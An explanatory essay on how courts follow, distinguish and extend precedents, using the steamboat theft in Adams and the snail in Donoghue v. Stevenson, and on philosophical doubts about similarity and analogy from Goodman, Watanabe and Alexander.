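# Competing Analogies and the Practice of Distinguishing Cases

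## What does it mean to follow, extend or distinguish a decided case?

Reasoning from decided cases means settling a new question by looking at how people settled earlier ones. Courts in common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, ordinarily work this way, and whole areas of their law (contract, trusts, much of the law on compensation for harm) grew out of past judgments rather than statutes. Moral philosophers also argue from cases, as does anyone who tells a friend that she should forgive a broken promise because she forgave an earlier one. The method has two old problems. Several past cases may resemble the new one but support opposite results, which is known as competing analogies. And because no two situations are identical, someone who dislikes the result a past case supports can look for a difference and use it to set the case aside.

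### A theft on the steamer *Drew*

On the night of 17 June 1889 Harry Adams took the steamer *Drew* from New York to Albany, on his way to St. Paul, Minnesota. He had paid the regular charge for a stateroom, a private cabin. He locked the door, fastened the windows, left $160 in his clothing and went to bed. During the night a thief took the money, apparently by reaching through the window. A jury found that Adams had not been careless and that $160 was a reasonable sum to carry for such a journey. The remaining question of law was whether the steamboat company had to repay him even though nobody had proved it negligent.

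Under the common law, an innkeeper was strictly liable for the theft of his guests' money and belongings, meaning he had to pay even if he had not been careless. But the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, had held in *Carpenter* that a railroad running sleeping cars owed nothing for money stolen from a passenger in his berth unless the passenger proved negligence. A steamboat cabin resembles a room at an inn because it is a rented bedroom with a lock on the door, but it also resembles a sleeping-car berth because it is a bed on a public conveyance.

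In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896), Judge O'Brien chose the analogy to an inn, and the rest of the Court of Appeals agreed. He reasoned that the common law had put a heavy duty on innkeepers because guests have to trust them and innkeepers have unusual opportunities for fraud and theft. A passenger takes a stateroom for the same reasons that a guest takes a room, and the steamboat company has the same opportunities, so he concluded that the steamer was, for practical purposes, "a floating inn".

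O'Brien still had to distinguish *Carpenter*, and he offered several differences. Sleeping-car companies were neither innkeepers nor carriers. The passenger's contract for transport was with the railroad, and the berth was an extra for those willing to pay. Sleeping cars were a modern convenience to which courts had never extended the old rule. And a traveler in an open berth does not expect the protection from thieves that he expects behind a locked door. These differences are not equally persuasive. Novelty hardly separates the two cases, since the same opinion describes passenger steamers as "modern floating palaces". The open berth is more relevant, though one could as easily argue that a passenger sleeping without a door needs more protection from the company. Legal theorists still dispute which consideration decided the case.

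Judges elsewhere had already disagreed about whether a steamboat should be treated like an inn. In Michigan in 1866, Rebecca McKee sued over $31.76 and a gold chain that had disappeared from her stateroom, where a stewardess had plugged a broken window with a pillow. Christiancy, in *McKee v. Owen*, thought that a steamboat owner who gives a passenger a bedroom invites her to undress, fall asleep and stop guarding her purse, and so gives her the same assurance as an innkeeper gives his guest. He argued that where all the reasons are the same, the law should be the same. His colleague Campbell granted the resemblance but refused to draw any conclusion from it. He argued that people had always had to eat and sleep on voyages, that nobody had ever called a shipmaster an innkeeper for feeding his passengers, and that many other trades offered as good a chance to conspire with thieves. He considered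 the rule for innkeepers a harsh exception that courts had no authority to extend. The judges split two to two, so the lower court's ruling for the boat's owners stood. The Massachusetts court took Campbell's side in *Clark v. Burns* (1875). Gray called the liabilities of carriers and innkeepers "similar" but "distinct", said that steamboat owners were not innkeepers, and declined to hold them liable as carriers for a watch that a passenger had kept beside him at night.

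The same problem arises outside cases about boats. McMahon and Bonneau (2017), in *Analogical Reasoning*, a chapter written for law students, describe a dinner guest who promises a fruit dessert and arrives with a tomato and goat cheese torte. Tomatoes have seeds like blueberries, which suggests they are fruit, but they are savory like carrots, which suggests they are vegetables. Flavor matters more at a dinner party and seeds matter more in an agricultural study, so which likeness counts depends on the purpose of the comparison. That is sound advice when everyone agrees about the purpose. Christiancy and Campbell considered much the same resemblances but disagreed about whether the reasons usually given for the innkeeper's liability were good enough to justify extending it beyond inns.

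### The trust example

Lawyers have separate names for the things a court can do with a past case, and an example from Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces most of them. In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds property for the benefit of another, the beneficiary. Suppose a trustee wrongfully gives the property away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. The beneficiary argues that the recipient received trust property, that the transfer was a breach of trust, and that the recipient paid nothing. The recipient answers that the trustee had good title to the property and the legal power to transfer it, and that the recipient acted in good faith, without knowing of the breach. The court rules for the beneficiary, holding that someone who receives trust property through a breach of trust, without paying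 for it, must give it back.

The decision is now a **precedent**, a past decision that later decision-makers must take into account when a like case arises. A precedent resolves a disputed point of law, and most lawsuits do not produce one because the parties agree on the law and disagree only about what happened. Courts in common law systems treat a precedent as part of the law itself, so a later court may have to apply one it thinks is mistaken. Expert advice does not have this authority, since someone who follows an experienced judge because she is probably right can stop on finding that she was wrong.

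On the usual view, the later court must apply the **ratio** (in full, *ratio decidendi*), the ruling for which the precedent is authority, which consists of the facts the earlier court treated as enough for its result. In the trust case, these facts are trust property, a breach of trust and no payment. Other remarks in the judgment are *obiter dicta*, things said by the way, and do not bind anyone.

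The ratio can be hard to find. Judges rarely write it out, and when they do, later courts need not treat the wording as fixed. Readers have to reconstruct it from the whole judgment and can misjudge how general it is. Lamond discusses the well-known case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and who won against the manufacturer although she had no contract with him. The product could be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that can injure people if its maker is careless, and the ruling covers much more under the last description than under the first. *Carpenter* raises the same problem. Its ratio did not cover Adams if it concerned only berths in railway sleeping cars, but if it concerned any carrier that supplies its passengers with beds, it covered him fully, and O'Brien needed a good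 reason not to follow it.

When the facts of a new case fall within the ratio and nothing important sets them apart, the court follows the precedent and gives the same result. Suppose a second recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but before learning of the breach she relied on the gift and used the property as security for a loan, so returning it now would leave her worse off than if she had never received it. All three conditions of the old ruling hold, but the court may still decide that she keeps the property, leaving the beneficiary to claim its value from the trustee. This is called **distinguishing** the precedent. The court declines to follow it, even though it seems to apply, because of a difference in the facts, but still treats it as correctly decided.

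Lamond identifies two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep every condition in the old ratio and may only add to them, and the earlier case must still come out the same way under the new ruling. The decision for the second recipient meets both limits. It keeps the conditions that the recipient received trust property, through a breach of trust, without paying, and adds that she relied on the gift to her detriment. The first recipient had not relied on anything, so she would still lose. A third recipient who paid nothing and did not rely on the gift would also lose, because the first decision still applies to people in her position.

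Two failed attempts to distinguish a case show what the limits exclude. In the first, a judge rules that anyone who relied on receiving trust property may keep it, whether or not she paid. This drops the condition that the recipient did not pay, so the ruling also covers buyers, whom the original case never concerned, and is no longer just an exception to the original ruling. In the second, a judge finds the original decision harsh and rules that a recipient who did not pay may keep the property if she acted in good faith. This meets the first limit, because it keeps all the old conditions and adds one. But the recipient in the original case also acted in good faith and would have won under the new ruling, so the judge has contradicted the precedent while appearing to narrow it. Theorists, including the philosopher John Horty (2025), have built formal models to examine whether limits of this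 kind constrain judges much.

### Extending a case

Often no ratio covers the new facts. A court may then use an **analogy**, an argument that a case outside a precedent's ratio should be decided the same way because it is similar in a relevant respect. The court in *Adams* used the inn cases this way. The old rule concerned innkeepers and the *Drew* was a boat, so no inn case bound the court. O'Brien extended the rule because he thought the reasons behind it applied equally to the boat.

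Courts are not bound by analogies, which vary in strength, but weigh them along with other relevant considerations. A more specific similarity usually makes for a stronger argument because it leaves less room for important differences. Lamond observes that if people may lawfully consent to being tattooed, they may surely consent to a decorative branding. Boxing is a much weaker precedent for sadomasochism, although in both one person deliberately hurts another who has agreed to it.

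A court deciding whether to extend or distinguish a precedent looks for a good reason to treat two cases differently. But a court that distinguishes a precedent must still treat it as correct, while a court asked to extend one may refuse simply because it finds the reasoning poor. For centuries, the common law held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, lawyers increasingly saw this doctrine as archaic and objectionable, and nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a decision with no convincing rationale has no weight as an analogy, even though it still governs the cases within its ratio.

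### Why a lower court may distinguish what it cannot overrule

To remove a precedent's authority entirely, a court must **overrule** it on the ground that it was wrongly decided. A lower court can never overrule a higher one, and appeal courts usually hesitate to overrule themselves, commonly requiring the earlier decision to be plainly wrong and not merely doubtful. But any court may distinguish a precedent. While the House of Lords was the United Kingdom's highest court, the English Court of Appeal could not overrule the Lords' decisions but could distinguish them, even where the new facts fell squarely within the ratio.

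If precedents lay down rules as a legislature does, then distinguishing a case amends its rule, and it seems odd that a junior judge can amend the work of the most senior judges in the country. Some writers accept this and say that all courts have a residual power to narrow rules made by higher courts. In *Precedent in English Law*, a lecture he gave as a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, Leggatt (2024) concedes that the idea is logically coherent. But he sees no evident reason to give lower courts such a power, and he doubts that it describes what lawyers think they are doing when they distinguish a case. Lawyers say that overruling a decision changes the law, normally for past events as well, whereas they tend to say that distinguishing one recognizes an exception that the law had always allowed but nobody had yet needed to state.

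Lamond explains this better. On his account, the first court in the trust example weighed the facts before it and concluded that the beneficiary had the stronger claim; it did not legislate for all unpaying recipients. Later courts must accept that conclusion as correct. But the second recipient relied on the gift, a fact the first court never weighed, so a judge can find for her without implying that the first court made a mistake. Overruling does imply a mistake, and a hierarchy of courts has reason to reserve that finding for its highest courts. The account also explains why good faith could not serve as the distinction. The first court considered good faith and still decided against the recipient, so a judge who relies on it now is saying that the first court got the balance wrong.

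Judges can abuse the permission, especially when they disapprove of a precedent and cannot overrule it. From 1898 until 1966 the House of Lords considered itself bound by its own decisions. Leggatt recalls that Lord Denning, sitting there in the 1950s, disagreed with a decision about a paint shop and said that it might be "binding on your Lordships if there is another such paint shop anywhere", but not otherwise. Confining a case to paint shops breaks neither of the formal limits, but it violates the requirement to treat the precedent as correct if the judge's only objection to applying it elsewhere is that he thinks it was wrong. On Lamond's view, a new fact justifies a distinction only when it makes the case against the earlier result stronger than it was on the original facts.

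### Cases in moral argument

People constantly compare cases outside the courts too, but on different terms. Suppose a woman tells her brother that he must return a bicycle he was given, because the giver was only looking after it for a neighbor. A friend reminds her that she once kept a painting she had been given in the same way. She can accept the comparison and give back the painting. She can distinguish the painting, perhaps because she spent a lot of money restoring it before she knew whose it was. Or she can decide that the two cases are alike and that she was wrong about the bicycle.

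No institution forbids her the third response, whereas a judge must apply an indistinguishable precedent from a higher court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as the main contrast between legal and individual reasoning. A person's past decision may be evidence of what is right, or may have led others to rely on her, but the decision alone does not commit her. Comparing cases is still useful, since people are often surer of their judgments about particular situations than of any general theory. But the comparison tests both judgments, and she may revise either one or keep both without being able to say how they fit together.

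English judges were not always bound so strictly by precedent. Leggatt cites Chief Justice Vaughan, who held in 1672 that a judge who thought an earlier judgment mistaken should not repeat it, because a wrong done to one person does not justify wronging another. The strict doctrine became established only in the nineteenth century, once reformers had given the courts a clear hierarchy.

Vaughan's objection is a good one, and appeals to equality do not answer it, because an error that harmed one litigant should not be inflicted on the next for that reason. Appeals to expectation are also weak, because people are entitled to expect courts to follow past mistakes only if courts already have good reason to do so. Predictability is a more persuasive defense. Many judges with differing values apply the same fragmentary body of law, and people need to know in advance what those judges will do so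 that they can arrange their affairs. But following precedent also does harm by keeping bad decisions in force, which is why Lamond thinks the benefit of predictability may support a weaker doctrine than many common law countries have. Committees and companies face a milder version of the same trade-off. They often follow their own past decisions, and sometimes they grant a request on the express condition that it sets no precedent.

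## Why can a difference between two cases always be found?

Any two cases differ at least in their time or place, so a lawyer can always find a difference to cite, and she can always find a likeness too. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin illustrated this with plums and lawnmowers, which both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and cannot hear well. Such likenesses and differences can be listed without end.

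In a passage of Plato's *Protagoras* that the blog Evolving Thoughts quotes, a speaker says that everything resembles everything else in some way, even white and black. He adds that it is unfair to call things alike because of one small resemblance. That seems right, but it assumes that some resemblances matter more than others, and anyone who wants to follow past cases needs to know which ones do.

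### Goodman's objections to similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known attack on similarity in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). Philosophers had used similarity to explain how pictures represent things, what makes two marks the same letter, and why we may expect the future to be like the past. Goodman argued that similarity explains none of this until someone says in what respect the things are alike. The future, he pointed out, will resemble the past in some respect whatever happens. Suppose a scientist's measurements lie on a straight line. A new point on the line would continue the pattern, but so would a point far from it, since one can always draw some curve through the old points and the new one. A judge working from past decisions is in a similar position. Innkeepers had to pay for thefts and sleeping-car companies did not, and either result for the steamer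 *Drew* would have continued some pattern that fit both rulings.

Goodman also tried to define similarity and found that each attempt failed. If sharing one property is enough to make two things similar, then everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. The natural repair is to call one pair more alike than another when it has more properties in common. Goodman replied that "any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two".

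One could count only the important properties, or add up their importance. Goodman accepted that people do this but pointed out that importance changes with the person and the occasion. A bystander at an airport notices the shape and color of the luggage, the pilot cares about its weight, and the passengers care about who owns it and where it is going. Or suppose one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water colored bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colorless, but to a thirsty person the first and third are the similar pair.

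Another of his examples is relevant when lawyers cite several cases together. Of three discs, one is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Any two discs have a color in common, but no color appears on all three. Similarly, any two decisions in a line of precedents can share a feature even if no single feature is common to all of them.

### The ugly duckling theorem

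The physicist Satosi Watanabe turned the claim about counting into a theorem. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because if we measure likeness by counting shared properties, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

The proof uses four kinds of place where a traveler might fall asleep: a room at an inn, a stateroom on a steamer, a berth in a sleeping car, and a chair on the deck of a ferry. Each place belongs to exactly one kind. Let every combination of kinds count as a property. "Inn room or stateroom" can be described as being a rented room with a lock on the door, and "stateroom or berth" as being a bed on public transport. "Inn room, stateroom or deck chair" is also a property, although the only natural way to express it is "anywhere but a berth".

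Each kind is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, including the empty one. A stateroom and an inn room share a property when the combination includes both kinds. The berth and the deck chair may each still be in or out, so the stateroom and the inn room share 2 × 2 = 4 properties. By the same reasoning, a stateroom and a berth also share four.

| Shared by the stateroom and the inn room | Shared by the stateroom and the berth |
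|---|---|
| inn room or stateroom | stateroom or berth |
| inn room, stateroom or berth | inn room, stateroom or berth |
| inn room, stateroom or deck chair | stateroom, berth or deck chair |
| any of the four | any of the four |

Even the inn room and the deck chair share four properties. With n kinds, a property shared by two objects of different kinds must cover both of their kinds and may or may not cover each of the other n − 2, so the two objects share exactly 2^(n-2) properties. Each object also has 2^(n-2) properties that the other lacks. Goodman's version treats every individual thing as its own kind. If the world contained only three things, any two of them would share two classes, the pair and the whole trio. In an infinite world every pair shares infinitely many properties, so counting shared properties does not distinguish one pair from another there either.

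The list of properties could be shortened to exclude those that do not seem genuine, such as "anywhere but a berth", but the philosopher Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* finds that several ways of doing this do not help. Removing the properties that nothing has leaves every pair tied as before. If only the basic kinds are kept, things of different kinds share nothing, so every pair ties at zero. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a rule that admits "red and square" when something is both but excludes "red or square". However, being red is logically the same as being red or red-and-square, so the rule also excludes redness. Blumson shows that the rule leaves each thing with a single property, and every pair again ties at zero.

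He prefers to keep all the properties and give them different weights. In the example, suppose that being a rented room with a lock counts for ten and every other shared property counts for one. The stateroom then scores thirteen with the inn room and four with the berth. If being a bed on a public conveyance counts for ten instead, the stateroom scores four with the inn room and thirteen with the berth. O'Brien in effect gave the greater weight to the locked room when he called the *Drew* a floating inn, and he had to argue for that choice because counting properties could not have justified it.

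Blumson proposes a logical limit on the choice of weights, which is that a property should weigh at least as much as any looser one that follows from it. "Inn room or stateroom" must then weigh at least as much as "inn room, stateroom or deck chair", so an artificial list cannot outweigh the more specific likeness it contains. But the rule does not rank the locked room against the bed on a conveyance, since neither follows from the other. Blumson also leaves open whether the weights reflect human interests, as Goodman thought, or the nature of things, as the philosopher David Lewis thought.

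Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, takes the weights from information theory. Each class of things counts for more if a short computer program can generate it, and a single setting controls how much the length matters. If length does not matter, Watanabe's tie returns. Short descriptions are a reasonable guide for compressing data, but they do not track what matters in a lawsuit, where "he had to trust the company with his money while he slept" matters more than the shorter "his name was Harry".

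The weight people give a feature can also depend on what else they are comparing. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) modeled judgments of similarity by adding up the weighted features that two things share and subtracting those that only one of them has. He observed that when people compare only European countries, being European hardly affects their judgments. Adding a country from another continent makes that feature count, which may change how similar the European countries seem. If judges respond in the same way, a lawyer can change how similar two precedents seem by citing a third.

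Some properties fit every past case but support different predictions about the next one. Goodman's best-known example is "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record of past emeralds alone does not favor green for the next one. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) brought this puzzle and the ugly duckling under one general theorem. Similarly, lawyers regularly find that two descriptions of a precedent fit its facts equally well.

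### How general was the snail?

On the evening of 26 August 1928, a friend bought Mrs. Donoghue an ice cream and a ginger beer at the Wellmeadow Café in Paisley, Scotland. The café owner poured some of the ginger beer over the ice cream, and she drank it. When her friend poured the rest, a snail floated out. She sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500. There had been no trial, so the House of Lords had to assume that her story was true and decide whether it would make him liable. Scottish Law Reports' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) records that the House of Lords found for her, with two judges dissenting. According to the headnote, the summary printed above the judgment, a manufacturer of a product for human consumption owes the consumer a duty to take care if he means the product to reach the consumer as it left his factory, nobody is likely to be able to examine it on the way,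 and he knows that carelessness may cause injury.

The ruling's reach depends on which of the four descriptions of the bottle a later court adopts. If the ruling concerns beverages, it does not help a person who falls ill from tinned meat. If it concerns consumables, it covers the meat but probably not a harmful hairwash. If it concerns articles for human use, it covers the hairwash and a badly built coach, both from earlier cases that the judges discussed. If it concerns anything that can injure, it covers even cattle feed that poisons a farmhand. To defeat Mrs. Donoghue's claim, Stevenson's lawyers argued that there was no logical reason to treat food and drink differently from other articles. Once she had won, someone whose scalp was burned by hairwash could have used the same argument to extend the ruling.

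The facts of the trust case can also be described in several ways. The recipient paid nothing, and the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists different descriptions of that failure: she gave nothing in return, gave too little, did not pay a reasonable price, did not pay what the beneficiary would have accepted, or did not pay the best price the trustee could have got on the open market. All of these are true of her, but they can lead to different results for recipients in later cases. A person who pays one pound keeps the property if the decisive fact was that the first recipient gave nothing. A person who pays a fair price for a family house may still have to give it back if the test is what the beneficiary would have accepted, since the beneficiary might not have sold at any price.

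### Strict and loose readings

Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, told beginning students in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that lawyers read precedents in two ways. On the strict reading, a case is authority only for its own facts, and a court that dislikes the case can keep narrowing its rule. Llewellyn's exaggerated example was a rule that applied only to red-haired people named Walpole in pale magenta Buicks. On the loose reading, a court takes a broad statement from the earlier judgment and applies it without much concern for the facts that prompted it. Lawyers read unwelcome precedents strictly and welcome ones loosely. Llewellyn argued that the profession accepts both readings, and that a judge may use both in one opinion without breaking any rule.

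In his *Donoghue* dissent, Lord Buckmaster read the precedent that helped Mrs. Donoghue narrowly and the one that hurt her broadly, within two paragraphs. In *Langridge v. Levy*, a man sold a gun for the use of the buyer's son, knowing it was dangerous, and the son won damages when it exploded in his hands. Buckmaster treated the seller's fraud as essential and said the case had no bearing on a careless maker of ginger beer. In *Winterbottom v. Wright*, a carelessly built coach broke down, and an injured man who had no part in the contract lost his claim. Buckmaster treated the coach as incidental and took the case to protect the manufacturer of any article.

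Buckmaster had reasons for both readings. The judge who decided the gun case had later explained it by the seller's false statement, and it is hard to see why the law should single out coaches. But in *George v. Skivington*, the hairwash case, Baron Cleasby had already said that the analogy with the gun was complete if one substituted negligence for fraud. Buckmaster thought this substitution impossible and said of the hairwash case that "few cases can have lived so dangerously and lived so long", but the majority approved it.

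Some theorists hoped to avoid the problem by looking beyond what judges say. Arthur Goodhart, an American-born jurist at Oxford, proposed that a case binds later courts through its material facts, the ones that mattered to the result. Julius Stone, who taught law in Sydney, answered that the same facts can be described at different levels of generality, so a single case yields many competing rulings. He used *Donoghue* as his example. Combining the four descriptions of the bottle with three of what was inside it (a snail, a foreign body, anything harmful) and three of Mrs. Donoghue (a guest whose friend bought the drink, any consumer, anyone the maker could expect to hurt) gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 rulings, and she wins under every one of them. In Stone's view, a later court has to choose among such rulings, and the result of the earlier case does not determine which it should choose.

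This is a strong argument against Goodhart if the court's reasoning plays no part in identifying the material facts. It is weaker against ordinary practice, in which lawyers read the whole judgment. A court that relies on the consumer's inability to inspect a sealed bottle gives later judges a reason to focus on the seal rather than the snail. Lamond accepts that a judgment sometimes leaves the level of generality unclear, but says its reasoning tends to support one level over another.

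The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a similar point about examples in *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat in church. Another takes off his hat at the door and says that this is the right way to behave. The second boy could wonder whether he must use the same hand, move as slowly, or put the hat under the seat, and whether he may put it on again once he is inside. Hart argued that the first boy's verbal rule removes only some of this uncertainty, because general words also have doubtful cases. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but people may disagree about roller skates. Writing out the ratio of a precedent would therefore reduce the uncertainty without ending it.

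### Stating a difference and justifying it

None of this shows that precedents never constrain anyone. A skeptic can draw that conclusion from Watanabe's theorem only by assuming that every class of cases matters equally. The theorem shows what follows from this assumption but doesn't support it. Blumson finds the consequence barely believable, and so rejects the idea that resemblance depends on how many properties things share. A lawyer can reject it too, because it implies that an inn room is as similar to a deck chair as to a stateroom.

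Goodman thought that similarity is clear enough once the context is fixed. He compared it to motion, which makes sense only relative to something but is still real to a person standing on a platform. In law, the disputed question supplies much of the context. Lamond points out that knives resemble guns if the question is about weapons, and teaspoons if it is about cutlery. Goodman added that once we say in what respect two things are alike, we can usually drop the word "alike". Instead of saying that two suitcases are similar in weight, we can say that they weigh about the same. O'Brien's comparison of a steamer to an inn arguably works this way too. Once he had said that guests and passengers must both trust whoever houses them overnight, the resemblance added little to the reason, though it remains open whether such a reason has to be a general principle.

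Suppose the steamboat company had argued that Harry Adams lost his money in June, whereas the thefts in the inn cases happened in winter. To rely on that difference, even if it were real, the company would have to explain why the month affects who should bear the loss, and accept that it must pay passengers robbed in January. Lamond's test for judges, that a new fact must strengthen the case against the earlier result, also excludes differences that are real but irrelevant. One trust case may concern land and another movable goods, or one trust may be express and the other implied, but the judge has to follow the precedent if the difference raises no special consideration.

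This answers the example of the red-haired Walpoles, but not Llewellyn's observation, which concerned readings that competent lawyers accept and did not depend on counting every conceivable property. A reasonable person might defend distinctions based on the open berth, the seller's fraud or the sealed bottle. How much freedom judges have depends on how often such differences turn up on both sides of a case, which a theorem about counting cannot show.

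Hart's boy probably never wonders whether it matters which hand he uses to take off his hat, because he knows enough about churches and his father to see that it doesn't. But suppose a friend invites him to a synagogue. It is a house of worship with a congregation and a service, so he takes off his hat at the door, as he learned to do in church. He then finds that the men inside have covered their heads as a sign of respect.

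## Can an analogy decide a case without a principle behind it?

The boy in the synagogue made a sensible comparison but got the answer wrong because he did not know why men take off their hats in church. If his father had explained that it was a sign of respect, the boy could have asked how people show respect in a synagogue. Some legal theorists conclude that a comparison is only as good as the reason behind it, and that anyone who has the reason does not need the comparison. Others reply that people, including judges, often see a likeness correctly long before they can explain it.

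### The husband and the boyfriend

Suppose a man gets into a woman's bed in the dark and has sex with her by pretending to be her husband, and a court convicts him of rape. A second man does the same to another woman, but pretends to be the boyfriend she lives with. If the first ruling covers only impersonating a husband, the court must decide whether to extend it by analogy.

Whether the analogy holds depends on why the first man was guilty. One explanation is that the woman agreed to have sex with a particular person and he was somebody else. The second woman made the same mistake, so the analogy holds. Another explanation, which some nineteenth-century judges gave, is that a wife agrees to marital intercourse and what takes place is adultery, a different kind of act. On that view the analogy fails, because sex with the second woman's boyfriend would not have been marital intercourse either.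 The facts of the two cases are the same under both explanations, but the difference between a husband and a boyfriend matters only under the second. The English Court of Appeal upheld a conviction for impersonating a boyfriend in *R v Elbekkay* (1995).

The reason a court gives also affects later cases. Suppose a third man uses his own name but lies about being a surgeon. The woman is mistaken about his job, but she knows which man she is with. A court that convicted the second man because his victim was wrong about "who he was" would now have to say whether that phrase covers a man's job as well as his identity.

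The example supports the modest claim that a likeness matters only if there is a reason it matters. People often combine this with two stronger claims. One is that the reason must be a rule or principle that also covers other cases. The other is that somebody must be able to state the reason before making the comparison. One can accept the modest claim and reject the other two, although critics and defenders of analogy sometimes argue as if one had to accept or reject all three together.

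### Alexander's objection

The best-known attack on legal analogy comes from *Bad Beginnings* (1996) by Larry Alexander, a law professor at the University of San Diego. Alexander thinks that past decisions can bind later courts to the extent that they lay down rules. But he rejects the belief that lawyers have a special method for comparing the facts and outcomes of past cases with a new case to see which it most resembles. Lawyers using this method would have to set aside the reasons that earlier judges gave, because a court that applied those reasons would deduce its answer from them and would not need to compare cases.

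*Adams* illustrates his argument. If Judge O'Brien had only listed resemblances and announced that the stateroom was more like an inn than a sleeping car, the argument would, on Alexander's view, have had no rational force, because nothing would have shown that those resemblances were the relevant ones. O'Brien could have filled the gap with a rule from an earlier court, but then he would have been interpreting the rule and deducing a result. Or he could have asked what was morally right between a sleeping passenger and a steamboat company, which is ordinary moral reasoning. Either way, the rule or the moral principle decides the case, and calling the steamer an inn only states the result.

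One might object that moral reasoning also compares cases. Philosophers often use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles to fit her judgments about particular cases, and her judgments to fit her principles, until they agree. Alexander accepts the method but denies that it is what lawyers mean by analogy. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium can abandon any judgment she no longer believes, trust philosophers more than courts, and invent cases with whatever details she likes. A judge reasoning by analogy has to treat other people's decisions as fixed, and she knows them only through written opinions, in which earlier judges recorded the facts they thought important. If an earlier judge thought only the broken agreement mattered, he may have written little more than that John Doe made an agreement with Jane Roe and broke it, which leaves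 a later judge very little to compare.

That leaves one way for analogy to be a distinct method. Judges might look for principles that no earlier court announced but that would justify the earlier outcomes taken together, as Ronald Dworkin's theory of law requires. Alexander thinks this is the best account of analogy so far, but that it fails because some of the earlier outcomes were wrong.

### A whale among the fish

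Judges are fallible, and important cases are often decided by a single vote. Believers in analogy who discard the stated reasons for past decisions but trust the outcomes would have to explain why judges so often give wrong reasons but never reach wrong outcomes. If some outcomes were wrong, a principle that justifies all of them justifies some injustice. Alexander cites *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains. A principle drawn from *Plessy* and similar decisions would be correct only if "separate but equal" were just.

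Alexander compares the judge to a zoologist who takes over a half-finished classification. Her predecessor has listed the flounder, mackerel, whale shark, whale and porpoise as fish, and the elephant, bat, kangaroo and pig as mammals. She has to accept the list as authoritative and classify a seal. A seal resembles a porpoise in some ways and a bat in others, and Alexander says that any choice between them would be arbitrary. If she goes on to otters, beavers and bears, her answers will probably depend on the order she takes them in.

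The list is less hopeless than he suggests, because every animal it counts as a fish spends its whole life in the water and none of the listed mammals does. Seals come out of the water to give birth, so the zoologist could classify the seal as a mammal and defend her choice. Her principle would be no use to anyone studying anatomy or descent, but it might help a harbor official who had to sort animals quickly. People can therefore find a principle that fits the starting cases even when some of those cases are mistaken, but it is likely to be wrong for the purpose the classification was meant to serve.

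The objection then depends on what law is for. Alexander regards law as a moral enterprise, but he accepts that a clear rule can be worth following even if it is morally imperfect, because people can plan around it. Principles inferred from past decisions are seldom that clear, and some of the decisions that shaped them were unjust, so they offer neither the certainty of a rule nor the correctness of a good moral principle. He adds that the principle that best fits a record of right and wrong decisions is to do what is right except in the past cases that were wrongly decided. A judge who followed it would use ordinary moral reasoning in every new case.

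Defenders of analogy sometimes argue that equality entitles today's litigant to the treatment yesterday's received. Alexander replies that if past decisions include both right and wrong ones, equality with the people who were treated wrongly means inequality with those who were treated rightly. He also agrees with Chief Justice Vaughan that a past wrong is no reason to repeat it, since executing one innocent person is no reason to execute a second. This argument is decisive for grave wrongs but less so for small departures from the best rule. Kaptein and van der Velden (2018), in *Analogy and Exemplary Reasoning in Legal Discourse*, imagine a twin who complains that her sibling got more pocket money. She seems to have a point, even if the sibling got too much. Her parents could also restore equality by giving the sibling less next time, but a court usually cannot make a similar correction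 after it has finally decided a lawsuit.

The worry about bad starting points also applies to *Adams*. In Michigan, Judge Campbell had called the innkeepers' rule a harsh exception, and if he was right, O'Brien extended a mistake to steamboats. An abstract for a talk at ArgLab, a research group in Lisbon, shows how hard it is even to state O'Brien's argument. He pointed to the trust guests place in an innkeeper and the innkeeper's opportunities for theft. He may have meant that these facts are why the law holds innkeepers liable, or that they are a reason it should. The talk defends the first reading but admits that a premise about what the law does hardly seems enough to establish what a court should do next. On the second reading, O'Brien needed the innkeepers' rule to be a good one, and he could then have argued for the passenger directly from whatever makes it good.

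### What judges are doing when they compare

If analogy is not a method, the many comparisons in judges' opinions need another explanation. In *The Banality of Legal Reasoning* (1998), Alexander says that lawyers reason in the same three ways as everybody else. They argue about what is right, gather evidence about facts, and make deductions from rules. When no rule covers an accident at a railway crossing, they ask what fairness requires and whether making drivers stop, look and listen would do more good than harm. When a precedent sets a rule, they work out what it means and apply it. Otherwise they treat old decisions as facts that matter because people have relied on them or because the judges who made them may have been wise.

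Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), applies the same argument to a dispute about a cave. One party owns the land above the disputed part of the cave, and the other owns the distant entrance. Earlier cases gave mineral deposits to the owner of the surface, and the court gives the cave to the surface owner too. Caves and minerals are both underground, but this does not by itself show that the law should treat them alike. A rule that everything beneath a piece of land belongs to the landowner could justify the decision. Such a rule is easier to apply than one that gives underground resources to whoever can develop them best, and it probably causes fewer quarrels. In Sherwin's view, a judge who compares the cave to a mineral deposit is either following an intuition, which justifies nothing, or making a rule and applying it without saying so.

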